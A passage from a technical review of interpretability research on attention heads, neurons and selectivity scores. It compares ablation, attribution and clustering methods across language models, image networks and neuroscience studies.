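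Two heads in the same layer, both known as induction heads, show how much a head's score can depend on the test. One continues a repeated sequence mainly when at least two preceding tokens match. Its induction score was below 0.3 on sequences with a one-token match and above 0.7 with longer matches, while the other head scored about 0.7 even with one-token matches. When Kissane and colleagues altered real passages so that only one token still matched, the first head's score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the second still scored 0.43. The two heads would therefore score very differently on a test with one-token matches but similarly on one with longer matches. Still, the first head behaves quite predictably once its description includes the length of the match, which counts against the idea that it has no stable role.

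Kissane and colleagues also used features to correct part of the account of the indirect-object circuit. The original study found that the circuit's induction heads pass on a signal about the position of the repeated name, but it did not establish what the signal contained. Kissane and colleagues found that the signal records whether the name came before or after the "and" joining the two names. When they changed all the names, added text at the start and inserted more between the two mentions of the repeated name, the signal still preserved 93% of the model's preference for the correct answer, measured against removing the heads' output. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it preserved only 43%.

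This also complicates the label "S-inhibition", the name for heads that turn attention away from the repeated name. Kissane and colleagues examined how one of these heads affects a later name-mover head. The head reduced attention to the name after "and" when the repeated name came second in the pair, but increased it when the repeated name came first and the name after "and" was the correct answer. The label describes only the first case, while "use the position relative to 'and' to direct attention to the correct name" would cover both.

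### Three heads in Claude Haiku 3.5

Luger and colleagues studied a few heads in a newer model more closely. One is the head that links line breaks, the two parts of a year and the pieces of a long word. Earlier researchers had studied only how this head handles line breaks, and called it a line-width head because it helps the model count the characters in each line. On ordinary text, most examples fitted at least one of the three behaviours.

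Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that these behaviours are separate, because the clusters appear in the head's queries, keys and outputs, and because the features that the head's weights link most strongly to years are all about years. A more direct test, which they have not run, would be to build three heads with one behaviour each and check that the three together reproduce the original's output.

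Even in this clear case, they at first knew the head's behaviour but not its exact limits. The tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 the same way, yet the head attends strongly only for 1000 to 1986. They found this cutoff by trying one year after another in the same sentence, after the attention patterns and attributions had failed to show it.

The multiple-choice head, or "answer-selection head", by contrast, has activations that form one continuous cloud, and it may perform a single general operation. Yet its features differ so much between settings that a census like the one of GPT-2 Small might well have classified it as polysemantic. The Haiku study provides a convincing example of several behaviours in one head, but it also gives reason to question how often unrelated features indicate unrelated behaviours.

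A third head attends mostly between places, people and teams, and seems to pick out the item that doesn't belong. Luger and colleagues generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities and claimed they were all in one country, when one was foreign. In 98% of these, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any other city.

The head's weights show how this works. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities are somewhat similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the query and key weights transform them, the similarity is −0.47 for the country's own cities and close to zero for cities elsewhere. The head therefore suppresses attention to members of the same set, which leaves more attention for the outsider.

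On ordinary text the pattern was much less clear. Some examples had no outsider, and others weren't about places. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a", because an earlier head had copied Zambia-related features to the position of "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When Luger and colleagues changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. When they substituted the other 51 African countries, the median attention was 0.27.

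This is one of the best arguments against treating a head's profile as a property of the head alone. The head responded to information that an earlier head had placed at an unrelated word, so sorting the text by its words would not have predicted the response. If the earlier head worked differently, this head's measured response to the same passage would change, even if its own weights stayed the same.

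### Gates that open in one run and close in another

Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, point out that common tests of an explanation assume that ablating one component has the same effect whether or not another is present. Heads often violate this assumption. If two heads do the same job and either is sufficient, ablating one has little effect and ablating both has a large one, so a profile built from single ablations would make both heads look unimportant.

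*Causal Head Gating* deals with such interactions by fitting the gates on all the heads together, with the model's own weights unchanged. If $G_{\ell,h}$ is the gate on head $h$ in layer $\ell$, each fit minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(G)=-\sum_{(x,y)}\log P(y\mid x;G)-\lambda\sum_{\ell,h}\sigma^{-1}(G_{\ell,h})$$

The first term is the model's error in predicting the target text $y$ from the prompt $x$. The second uses the inverse sigmoid $\sigma^{-1}$, which rises as a gate opens, so a positive $\lambda$ pushes gates open and a negative one pushes them closed. The method clips this term so that it mainly moves gates that make no difference to the task. The gates are first fitted without pressure. Two more fits then start from that result, one with pressure to open, which produces the gates $G^{+}$, and one with pressure to close, which produces $G^{-}$.

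| Role | $G^{+}$ | $G^{-}$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | $G^{-}$ |
| Interfering | Low | Low | $1-G^{+}$ |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | $G^{+}(1-G^{-})$ |

The formula for irrelevance in the paper's text, $G^{-}(1-G^{+})$, differs from the one in its table and must be a mistake. A perfectly irrelevant head has $G^{+}=1$ and $G^{-}=0$, so it scores 1 by the table's formula but 0 by the text's.

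The researchers applied the method to four Llama 3 models and repeated each fit with ten random seeds. Across all tasks, 84% of heads scored at least 0.5 for facilitation or interference with at least one seed. Far fewer reached that score with every seed, as these ranges across the four models show.

| Task | Facilitating in any seed | Facilitating in all ten | Interfering in any seed | Interfering in all ten |
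|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 68–73% | 0.7–1.5% | 51–59% | 0–0.2% |
| Common sense | 57–75% | 3–19% | 22–56% | 0–0.6% |
| Mathematics | 74–81% | 18–38% | 14–47% | 0.1–1.3% |

For a given task, however, the overall distribution of scores was nearly the same in all four models. The researchers conclude that a model contains many overlapping sets of heads that can each do the task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. As the third view predicts, the task's need for heads stays about the same across models, but no particular head is required.

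However, these figures make the heads look less stable than they are. A head with a 10% chance of passing the threshold in each fit has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten independent fits, and a head with a 90% chance in each fit has only a 35% chance of passing all ten. So a wide gap between "any" and "all" can appear even if most heads lean strongly one way. The share of seeds in which each head facilitates would be more informative.

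The method also measures only whether a head is needed given the other gates, and the paper acknowledges that it doesn't identify what the head computes. If two heads do the same job, pressure to close gates may shut one of them in one run and the other in the next. Each would then switch between facilitating and irrelevant while performing the same operation. In mathematics, up to 38% of heads facilitated in every run, possibly because fewer heads can substitute for one another.

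Groups of heads can have a more stable function than their members. In another experiment, the researchers fitted gates to make Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fail when it had to infer a task from examples but still succeed when given an instruction. They used six simple word tasks, each time fitting the gates on five and testing them on the sixth. Accuracy with examples fell to zero on every held-out task, while accuracy with instructions held up on three of the six. On turning singular nouns into plurals, accuracy with instructions fell from 98% to 21%. When the researchers instead fitted gates to make the model fail with instructions but succeed with examples, accuracy on that task fell from 98% to 0% with instructions and only from 98% to 92% with examples. The two abilities therefore depend on partly separate groups of heads, and the degree of separation varies by task.

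### Smaller units in place of heads

If heads are the wrong unit, researchers need a better one. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, propose replacing each attention layer with a much larger set of simpler heads, which they call Lorsa heads. They train the replacement to reproduce the original layer's output from the same input. A Lorsa head still spreads attention over earlier tokens, but it reads one number from each and writes in only one direction:

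$$z_i=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,(x_j\cdot w_v),\qquad \text{output}_i=z_i\,w_o$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$, $w_v$ is the direction the unit reads, and $w_o$ is the direction it writes. Like a neuron, each unit has a single activation $z_i$ at each position, so the scores designed for neurons apply to it directly. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 units replace the 12 heads of each layer, and each token uses only the 64 with the largest activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 units replace the 32 heads of each layer, and each token uses 128.

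Many of these units have narrow functions. One in Pythia performs induction only for the word "you", and another only for last names. For the prompt "36+62=", He and colleagues found three units in Llama that together identify the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 activates all three.

About a quarter of the units correspond to more than one original head, which He and colleagues count as evidence for attention superposition. The "you" unit is split almost equally between two heads, but both are induction heads. Luger and colleagues would probably not accept this as an example, because each head makes sense on its own. He and colleagues also cite the GPT-2 Small census as a failure to interpret more than 90% of heads, but the census found several tasks in most heads, which is a different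 problem from finding none.

The replacement also has limits. Groups of 64 units in Pythia share the same query and key weights, because giving each unit its own smaller set made the reconstruction much worse. The units within a group are therefore not fully independent. Most units are inactive, part of the original output remains unexplained, and the method can't detect a behaviour spread over several layers. Even so, Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* already lets users include the units in circuit diagrams of Qwen3-1.7B, alongside similar replacements for the MLP blocks.

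*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) looks for smaller units within heads. A matrix's singular vectors are the separate directions along which it acts. In an artificial model, attention depends on a small number of these directions only when a relevant pair of features is present, which suggests that the directions correspond to features.

### Why finer units still need scores

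Smaller units still need a measure of breadth. The units that He and colleagues describe include one for the word "you", one that follows the topic of the presidency through a passage, and several that attend to the first token of a text. These units clearly differ in breadth, but measuring by how much requires building a profile of each one and scoring it. How far a unit is spread over the original heads is also a matter of degree. The shares $h_{i,k}$ in the GPT-2 Small census form a profile of a feature over heads, and the effective number of that profile would measure how many heads carry the feature.

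These units are also narrow partly by design. Only 64 of about 6,000 are active at a time, so the average unit in Pythia is active on about 1% of tokens, whatever the original heads were like. Luger and colleagues object that one-dimensional outputs split up behaviours that may belong together, such as copying any repeated word. A general copying head would become hundreds of units, each for a different word, so a model full of generalists could appear to be made of specialists. They suspect that some functions need a unit with many output directions, close to an ordinary head.

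Whole heads also matter for managing memory. A model stores each head's keys and values to avoid recomputing them for earlier text, and this cache takes up a lot of memory in long conversations. An engineer can shrink a head's cache or remove the head, but can't free the memory used by one of its features while another feature still uses it. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* describes how the discovery of retrieval heads led to methods that compress the cache head by head.

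Units larger than heads would be too coarse for this purpose. *HydraHead* (2026) finds layers in Qwen3-1.7B that contain both heads that are critical for long contexts and heads that it can replace. A single attention mechanism for the whole layer would serve one of these groups badly, so it chooses a mechanism for each head. For such decisions, a head's three unrelated behaviours matter only because they make the head risky to remove. But removing one of two interchangeable heads makes the other essential, so an engineer who prunes by score has to measure the remaining heads again after each round of cuts.

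## Whether different scores agree, and whether specialists matter more

An engineer who uses a specialization score to decide which parts of a model to keep assumes that another reasonable score would pick out much the same components, and that removing the most specialized ones would harm the model's performance most. Researchers tested both assumptions on image networks before they had much evidence from language models.

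### Several verdicts on one butterfly unit

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020), Gale, Martin and colleagues applied several measures to the same 5,210 units of AlexNet, an early deep network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They used the 721,536 photographs that the network classified correctly, 1,241 of which showed Monarch butterflies. One unit responded to these butterflies more than to any other class.

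| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Butterflies among the 60 images that activate the unit most | 0.98 |
| Selectivity index | Average activation on butterflies and on all other images | 0.92 |
| Maximum informedness | Share of butterflies above the best threshold, minus the share of other images above it | 0.82 |
| Hit rate of the top 60 | Share of all butterflies that fall among those 60 images | 0.05 |

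By the first two measures, the unit is close to a perfect butterfly detector. But about 99% of the images above the threshold with the best informedness showed something other than a butterfly. A threshold that admits only the top 60 images removes nearly all these errors but misses 95% of the butterflies. The unit did not respond at all to 72 of the butterfly images.

These results are compatible because butterflies are rare in the data. A threshold that admitted every butterfly and a tenth of the other images would admit 1,241 butterflies and about 72,000 other images. The selectivity index is still high because the unit is inactive on 83% of images, which lowers its average for the other classes. Butterflies do raise the unit's activation a great deal, as the index shows, but the error count shows that a high activation is poor evidence of a butterfly.

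Gale and colleagues call precision and the selectivity index misleading. That criticism is fair if a researcher uses them to claim that a unit detects an object, but the index still describes how concentrated the unit's average responses are. The choice of score also changes how many units count as specialists. In one layer, 1,487 of 2,239 units had a selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9.

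Measures can also disagree about what a unit specializes in. For one unit, volunteers reported seeing dogs in computer-generated images that activated it strongly. The photograph that activated it most showed a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest average activation was "monitor".

### Two attribution methods, two circuits

Attribution scores should be easier to reconcile because they all estimate how much a component contributes to an output. Li and Subramani compared two methods on the same prompts in five language models.

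EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) compares a prompt with a corrupted version that has a different answer. It multiplies the difference in a component's activation between the two prompts by the gradient of the answer's log-probability. It averages the gradient over several points between the prompts because the gradient at any one point may be close to zero even for a component that matters.

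RelP (relevance patching) uses the same kind of product but replaces the ordinary gradient with a signal from layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides credit for an output among the parts that produced it. RelP treats attention weights and normalization scales as constants and needs only one backward pass.

Li and Subramani found an average rank correlation of 0.36 between the two methods' scores for heads and MLP blocks. For each method and each of six tasks, they then built a circuit from the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the examples. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components in both divided by the number in either. Changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, whereas EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped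 by 0.56.

The second figure is high partly because EAP-IG ranks MLP blocks very highly in some models. In Gemma 2 2B, MLP blocks make up 95% of the EAP-IG circuit for the indirect-object task, compared with 19% of the RelP circuit. The top 10% of the model's components is 23 components, and the model has only 26 MLP blocks, so two circuits made up almost entirely of MLP blocks must overlap. Under EAP-IG, different tasks shared more than 80% of their components in the two Gemma models, compared with less than half in the other three models.

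This doesn't explain away the disagreement between the methods. Their scores agreed best in the two Llama models, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.61, but even there the circuits for one task overlapped by only 0.15 to 0.45. For individual neurons, the average overlap across all models was 0.16.

One likely cause of the disagreement is that RelP holds attention weights constant. The S-inhibition heads in the indirect-object circuit work by changing where later heads attend, so RelP's scores should mostly miss this effect. EAP-IG's gradient does pass through the attention weights. The comparison may also exaggerate the disagreement, because it uses the size of RelP's scores without their sign. If EAP-IG's scores kept their sign, a harmful component could rank near the top of RelP's list and near the bottom of EAP-IG's.

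The two methods agreed much better on averages. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani measured how much more a circuit mattered to its own task than to other tasks, for circuits made from heads and MLP blocks, from neurons, or from sparse-autoencoder features. The two methods' results had a correlation of 0.87. A study can therefore describe a general pattern reliably even when its list of important components depends on the method.

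### Activation and relevance in language neurons

Scores based on activation can disagree just as much. LAPE and the overlap method both use neuron activations, but the sets of language neurons they selected in Llama-3.1-8B overlapped by only 0.15. The overlap method did better in the ablation test, which replaced activations with averages. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports that this did not disadvantage LAPE compared with setting activations to zero.

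In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) argue that activation is the wrong thing to measure, because a neuron can be active on a language without being needed for it. They use layer-wise relevance propagation to estimate each neuron's relevance to the output. For each language, they then calculate the kurtosis of a neuron's relevance across examples, which is high when a few examples have extreme values. They select neurons with high kurtosis relative to their layer and compare the values across languages.

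Le and Li masked neurons in LLaMA-2 7B and tested the model on multiple-choice questions in three languages. They also masked an equal number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Neurons masked | English accuracy | Chinese accuracy | Vietnamese accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| Vietnamese, by LAPE | 45.5% | 33.8% | 38.3% |
| Vietnamese, by CRANE | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% |
| Random control for Vietnamese | 44.9% | 32.7% | 36.0% |
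| Chinese, by LAPE | 45.9% | 34.1% | 37.8% |
| Chinese, by CRANE | 43.7% | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| Random control for Chinese | 43.8% | 31.7% | 36.0% |

CRANE's Vietnamese neurons clearly matter for Vietnamese, but masking them also lowered English accuracy by 10.6 percentage points. Its Chinese neurons fail by the method's own standard, since masking them damaged Vietnamese more than Chinese, and masking random neurons damaged Chinese more than masking CRANE's set did. The paper's combined score for targeted damage is 0.078 for CRANE's Chinese set and 0.153 for the random set. Le and Li nevertheless write that CRANE beats both alternatives in every setting.

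CRANE also differs from LAPE in two ways. It uses relevance instead of activation, and kurtosis across examples instead of entropy across languages, so the results can't show which change made the Vietnamese set more effective. A fair test of relevance would use it in LAPE's entropy formula and change nothing else.

The weak results for LAPE seem to conflict with those of Tang and colleagues, who found that ablating the neurons it selected mainly harmed the intended language, but the tests were different. Tang and colleagues measured how well the model predicted text in a language, while Le and Li used multiple-choice questions, which require only a letter. Guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy, and the model was already near that level in Chinese and Vietnamese, so it had little accuracy to lose. Le and Li also tested open-ended answers, and the Chinese rating rose from 2.37 to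 2.67 out of 10 after they masked LAPE's Chinese neurons. The starting rating was again low, well below that of the much larger model in which Tang and colleagues saw a sharp fall.

Other work shows that activation can identify neurons with large, targeted effects. In *Decodable but Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) studied three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. For each neuron, they calculated the share of its average absolute activation that came from each of English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. They then masked the 2% of neurons that leaned most towards each of the four and measured the rise in loss, minus the rise from masking random neurons.

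On the matching kind of text, the loss rose by an average of 1.82, 2.19 and 3.37 nats in the three models. On the other kinds of text, the average change was close to zero. A rise of 2.19 nats means the model gives the correct next token about a ninth of its former probability, on a geometric average. Unlike LAPE, this score accounts for how strongly a neuron responds, and it uses the value the neuron passes on instead of its gate alone. LAPE's failure in Le and Li's tests is therefore not a good reason to reject activation measures in general.

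### Ablating selective units one at a time

Morcos and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether specialists matter more. They calculated the selectivity index of each unit in three kinds of image network, then set each unit's output to zero in turn and recorded how the network's loss changed. If selective units were more important, removing them should have increased the loss more.

In a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a deeper network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. In a still larger network trained on ImageNet, removing selective units was no more harmful than removing unselective ones. Mutual information, which also detects units that carry information about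 several classes, was no better at predicting damage.

Depth could explain part of the negative correlation. Selectivity rose from early to late layers while the damage from ablation fell, so pooling the layers would produce a negative correlation even if no single layer had one. Morcos and colleagues therefore calculated the correlation separately for each layer. They still found a negative correlation in early layers, but not in later ones.

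The damage measure also puts specialists at a disadvantage because it averages the loss over all classes. If removing one unit raises the loss by 1 on one of CIFAR-10's ten classes and has no effect on the rest, the average loss rises by only 0.1. A unit whose removal raises the loss by 0.2 on every class would look twice as important, even though the first unit matters five times as much to its own class. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the same damage to one class would raise the average loss by only 0.001.

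In a 2018 follow-up described by Leavitt and Morcos, Zhou and colleagues looked at each class separately. Removing selective units reduced accuracy on particular classes, though not always on the class a unit preferred. Accuracy on other classes often rose enough to leave overall accuracy unchanged. A unit with low overall importance can therefore still have a considerable effect on a few classes.

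### Training networks for and against selectivity

Ablation shows what happens when a trained network loses a unit it learned to use, but it can't show whether the network needed selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by adding selectivity to the training objective:

$$\text{loss}=\text{classification error}-\alpha\,\overline{\mathrm{SI}}$$

Here $\overline{\mathrm{SI}}$ is the selectivity index averaged over the units in each layer and then over layers. Training reduces selectivity when $\alpha$ is negative and increases it when $\alpha$ is positive.

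For a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, lowering the average selectivity index from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Lowering it further, to 0.12, returned accuracy to about its original level. A network trained on CIFAR-10 could lose more than half its selectivity with no drop in accuracy, and nearly all of it with a drop of about two percentage points. Training for more selectivity reduced accuracy at every strength tested, down to about 25% on Tiny ImageNet at the strongest setting.

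Training against selectivity in individual units might have just spread it over combinations of units. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the combination with the highest selectivity. Training against selectivity lowered this maximum too, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. These layers, close to the output, still had selective combinations even though their individual units were less selective.

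The benefit of low selectivity also depends on the test. *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020), by the same two researchers, found that low selectivity made networks more accurate on images with ordinary defects such as noise, but more vulnerable to adversarial changes, which an attacker designs to cause mistakes.

These experiments show that an image network can do without much of the class selectivity it normally learns. They don't show that its specialists are useless, because a unit can specialize in a shape rather than a class. For example, a unit that responds only to a certain curve would have low class selectivity if many classes contain that curve.

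### Tests on language models

Leavitt and Morcos cite two early studies of language models whose results differ. In one, removing units selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective units. In the other, removing a well-known neuron that tracks whether a review is positive had mixed effects.

The experiment by Armstrong and colleagues gives clearer evidence that specialists matter for the condition they specialize in. In the largest model, masking the 0.5% of neurons most selective for Chinese raised the loss on Chinese by 6.09 nats. Masking the top 2% raised it by 8.58 nats, so the most selective quarter of those neurons accounted for most of the increase. But the random neurons used for comparison were not matched for how strongly they respond to Chinese, so masking the selected neurons may have raised the loss more partly because they were more active on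 Chinese.

Specialists are not necessarily more important overall. Armstrong and colleagues left out the 0.1% of neurons with the highest average activation because removing them harms the model's performance on every kind of text. Those neurons are generalists and probably matter more to the model than any language specialist. Similarly, Le and Li found that the neurons LAPE identified generally affected the exam scores less than random neurons did.

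A specialist can also matter outside the conditions used to identify it. When Armstrong and colleagues masked the neurons that leaned towards code, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 16 to 24 percentage points more than when they masked random neurons. Masking the neurons that leaned towards English had a smaller effect in all three models, even though the problems are in English. Mathematics was not among the four kinds of text in the profile, so a researcher relying on the score would not have expected the code neurons to matter this much for it.

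### How compensation hides a specialist's part

Ablation understates a component's contribution if other components make up for its loss. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small do this, and *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes similar behaviour between whole attention layers in a study of factual recall. The experiment measures how much each layer directly raises the logit of the most likely next token, then replaces one attention layer's output with its output from a different prompt and measures again. Another layer's contribution changes, making up for part of the loss.

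The same study found that late MLP blocks tend to lower the logit of the leading token. Suppose a head adds 5 to the correct token's logit. After its removal, a backup head adds 3 more than before and a late MLP block lowers the logit by 1 less, so the logit falls by only 1. This compensation can happen even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches units off during training and so might make a model better able to cope with missing parts.

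Compensation can make a specialist look like a generalist, as well as unimportant. Suppose a component contributes (6, 1, 1, 1) to four tasks, and only the first task has a backup. If the backup makes up for 5 of the 6, ablating the component gives a profile of (1, 1, 1, 1), and the selectivity index falls from 0.71 to 0.

Plain redundancy, where either of two units is enough, has a similar effect even though the other components don't change. Leavitt and Morcos point out that this can lead a researcher to dismiss a property the network depends on. They cite a 2018 study by Amjad and colleagues. Ablating single units supported the earlier finding that selective units are no more important than others, but ablating many units together suggested that selectivity was beneficial.

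This may be one reason Armstrong and colleagues found such large effects. By masking thousands of neurons with the same preference, they probably removed many of the substitutes too. But this measures the damage from removing the whole set, so researchers can infer little from it about any one neuron. A researcher can instead remove one head while holding all later components at their original values. In the example above, that would recover the head's direct contribution of 5 but miss anything the head does by influencing later components.

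### Errors and differences of definition

When two scores that estimate the same quantity disagree, at least one is wrong, and a more direct measurement can show which. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) makes this check with activation patching, a slow method that replaces each component's activation with one from another prompt. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, RelP's scores had a correlation of 0.956 with the patching results, while attribution with the ordinary gradient had a correlation of 0.006, which reflects measurement error in the gradient scores.

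Much of the disagreement between EAP-IG and RelP is probably of this kind, since both are meant to approximate patching. We can't tell from the GPT-2 Large result which is closer to patching in the newer models, because EAP-IG was designed to correct a weakness of the ordinary gradient. Researchers could find out by patching every head and MLP block on a sample of prompts, since each model has at most 1,188 of them in total.

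Even then, some of the disagreement might remain. Li and Subramani calculated RelP's signal at the corrupted prompt, which corresponds to restoring a component while the model is getting the answer wrong. EAP-IG averages over the range between the normal and corrupted prompts. If either of two heads is enough for the correct answer, restoring one in the corrupted run has a large effect, but removing one from the normal run has none. Both results are correct, because restoring a head tests whether it is sufficient and removing it tests whether it is necessary.

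The value used for ablation mattered less in these models. When Li and Subramani replaced activations with averages instead of zeros, the accuracy drops correlated with the original ones at 0.97 for circuits of heads and MLP blocks, and at 0.80 or higher for circuits of neurons.

The scores for the butterfly unit disagree because precision and hit rate measure different properties, so more data would not remove the disagreement. LAPE and the overlap method also measure different properties, as do selectivity and importance. A component can rank high on one scale and low on another and still have a stable place on each, so such cases give little support to the view that components have no fixed place. Compensation is better evidence, because ablating the same head can give different results depending on which other heads are working.

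## What is gained and lost by cutting a score into categories

Calling a component a specialist requires a threshold as well as a score. The choice of threshold matters less if the scores have a natural gap.

Suppose two models have ten components each, scored by their effective number of conditions over four tasks. The scores in model X are 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.8, 1.9, 2.1, 2.2, 2.6, 3.1 and 3.8. The scores in model Y are 1.1, 1.2, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 3.3, 3.5, 3.6, 3.8 and 3.9.

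| A specialist scores below | Specialists in X | Specialists in Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 | 5 |
| 2.0 | 5 | 5 |
| 2.5 | 7 | 5 |

Raising the threshold from 1.5 to 2.5 more than doubles the number of specialists in X, although no component changes. It also changes which model seems to have more specialists, from Y to X. With the threshold at 2.0, the components in X that score 1.9 and 2.1 get different labels, while those that score 1.1 and 1.9 get the same one.

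Language neurons seem closer to a continuum than to two separate groups. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* keeps a chosen percentage of neurons, starting with those that best separate some languages from the rest. It then ablates them and divides the damage to their own languages by the damage to other languages. In both models tested, this ratio kept falling as the percentage rose. A continuum would produce this pattern, because each looser cut-off admits slightly less specific neurons. Two well-separated groups would more likely produce a plateau followed by a drop.

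### Tests for natural gaps

The simplest check is to plot a histogram of the scores. If it has two peaks with a dip between them, a bimodality test can estimate how often a sample from a single-peaked distribution would show a dip that deep by chance.

In a histogram of scores, rarely active neurons can create a false peak of specialists. The histogram can also hide real groups, since specialists in French and specialists in code may have the same score but different profiles. It is therefore better to look for groups among the profiles.

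Clustering algorithms can do this, but the popular k-means method divides any data into as many groups as the researcher requests. Researchers need to know whether the groups are tighter than they would be in data without clusters. The gap statistic measures this:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(k)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{null}}[\ln W_k]-\ln W_k$$

Here $W_k$ is the total squared distance of the points from the centres of their $k$ clusters, and the first term is the average of $\log W_k$ in artificial data without clusters. *Subpopulations of neurons in lOFC encode previous and current rewards* applied this statistic to neurons in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex of rats and arrived at five groups that were active at different points in a task.

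The result depends on how the researcher builds the artificial data. The researcher could shuffle the responses to each condition among the components, but some heads matter more than others on every task, and shuffling destroys that pattern too. Real profiles could then look more structured than the shuffled ones even if they form a single elongated cloud.

*Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making* describes a test called ePAIRS that allows for an elongated cloud.

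1. Subtract each neuron's baseline and scale its response, so that only the shape of its profile counts.
2. Compress the profiles. In this study, 26 numbers per neuron preserved 98% of the variance.
3. For each neuron, find the average angle between its profile and those of its nearest neighbours.
4. Draw the same number of artificial neurons from a single bell-shaped cloud with the variance structure of the real data, and calculate the same angles.
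5. Compare the medians. If the real neurons form clusters, their neighbours will be closer and their median angle smaller.

Neuroscientists have reached different answers with similar tests. In *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014) asked whether neurons in the posterior parietal cortex of rats fall into categories or form one population that the brain uses in different ways. They favoured the second answer. They also found that the network's activity varied along different dimensions when the animal was deciding than when it was moving.

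*Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables* (Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) reports distinct groups of neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex of rats. Each group's profile matched one variable in a model of the animal's choices, such as its confidence. Neurons that send their output to the striatum, a deeper brain region, carried a single variable, the combined value of an option. The researchers identified those neurons by their connections instead of their responses, which makes this useful independent evidence. The two studies examined different regions and tasks, so both may be right.

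Other studies check whether different procedures find the same clusters. *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex* compares two clusterings and takes strong agreement as a sign of categories. *Distinct involvements of the subthalamic nucleus subpopulations in reward-biased decision-making in monkeys* used two clustering methods to find three groups of neurons, and the results agreed closely (a Rand index of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). But it notes that different cut-offs would give different groupings. Two methods can agree even when there is no natural gap between clusters, since both may split an elongated cloud of data points at about the same place.

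### Clusters among attention heads

Researchers have clustered attention heads for years, mostly to describe them. They usually studied BERT, a 2018 language model that reads text in both directions. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) measured how much attention patterns differed between every pair of heads, then plotted the heads in two dimensions so that similar ones were close together. It reports that the heads formed several clear clusters and that heads in the same layer were often near each other.

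*How Far Does BERT Look At* (2020) described each head in the larger version of BERT by 21 numbers that measured how far away it attended, averaged over 1,000 passages, and then grouped the heads into four clusters. Three or five clusters were also stable, but people could not tell the resulting patterns apart. Ease of interpretation is a sensible reason to choose four labels, but it doesn't show that the heads come in four kinds.

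*Induction Meets Biology* (2026) comes closer to testing its categories. It applied k-means to heads in two protein language models, which process sequences of amino acids instead of words. The usual methods for choosing the number of clusters gave ambiguous results. The researchers chose three because two clusters merged heads that favour particular amino acids with heads that attend to fixed positions. They then used a statistical test to confirm that the clusters were distinct.

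Tests of this last kind are convincing only if their measurements were not also used to form the clusters. Suppose a score follows a single bell curve and k-means splits it in the middle. The averages of the two halves will differ by 1.6 standard deviations, and with a few hundred heads that difference will be highly significant under almost any test, even though the scores contain no gap. Applying ePAIRS to the response profiles of heads would avoid this circularity.

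Another check is whether clusters recur in models trained separately. In their study of how heads differentiate, Wang and colleagues grouped the heads of a small transformer by how they developed during training. With two clusters, one group in the first layer contained the heads that attend to the current or previous token, and the other contained most of the remaining heads. Clusters found in one training run also fit the heads in other runs. The heads therefore differ in a repeatable way, but clustering can divide them more finely than the familiar labels do. With enough clusters, even the two induction heads fell into different groups.

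A few extreme scores are not evidence that the top heads are a separate kind. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) gave each attention head in a model with 410 million parameters a combined score for attending to words that settle the meaning of an ambiguous word. Most heads scored low, and a handful scored very high. Many continuous distributions, such as that of wealth, have this shape. To show that the top heads form a separate group, a researcher would have to find fewer heads just below them than a smooth tail would contain.

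### BERT heads and brain activity

In *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain*, Kumar, Sumers and colleagues (2024) found gradients among heads, though they did not set out to measure specialization. Using brain scans of 63 people listening to stories, they fitted a model that predicts activity in each of 192 small areas of the brain's language regions from the outputs of BERT's 144 heads. They measured how much each head contributed to predicting an area's activity by the size of the weights on that head's output.

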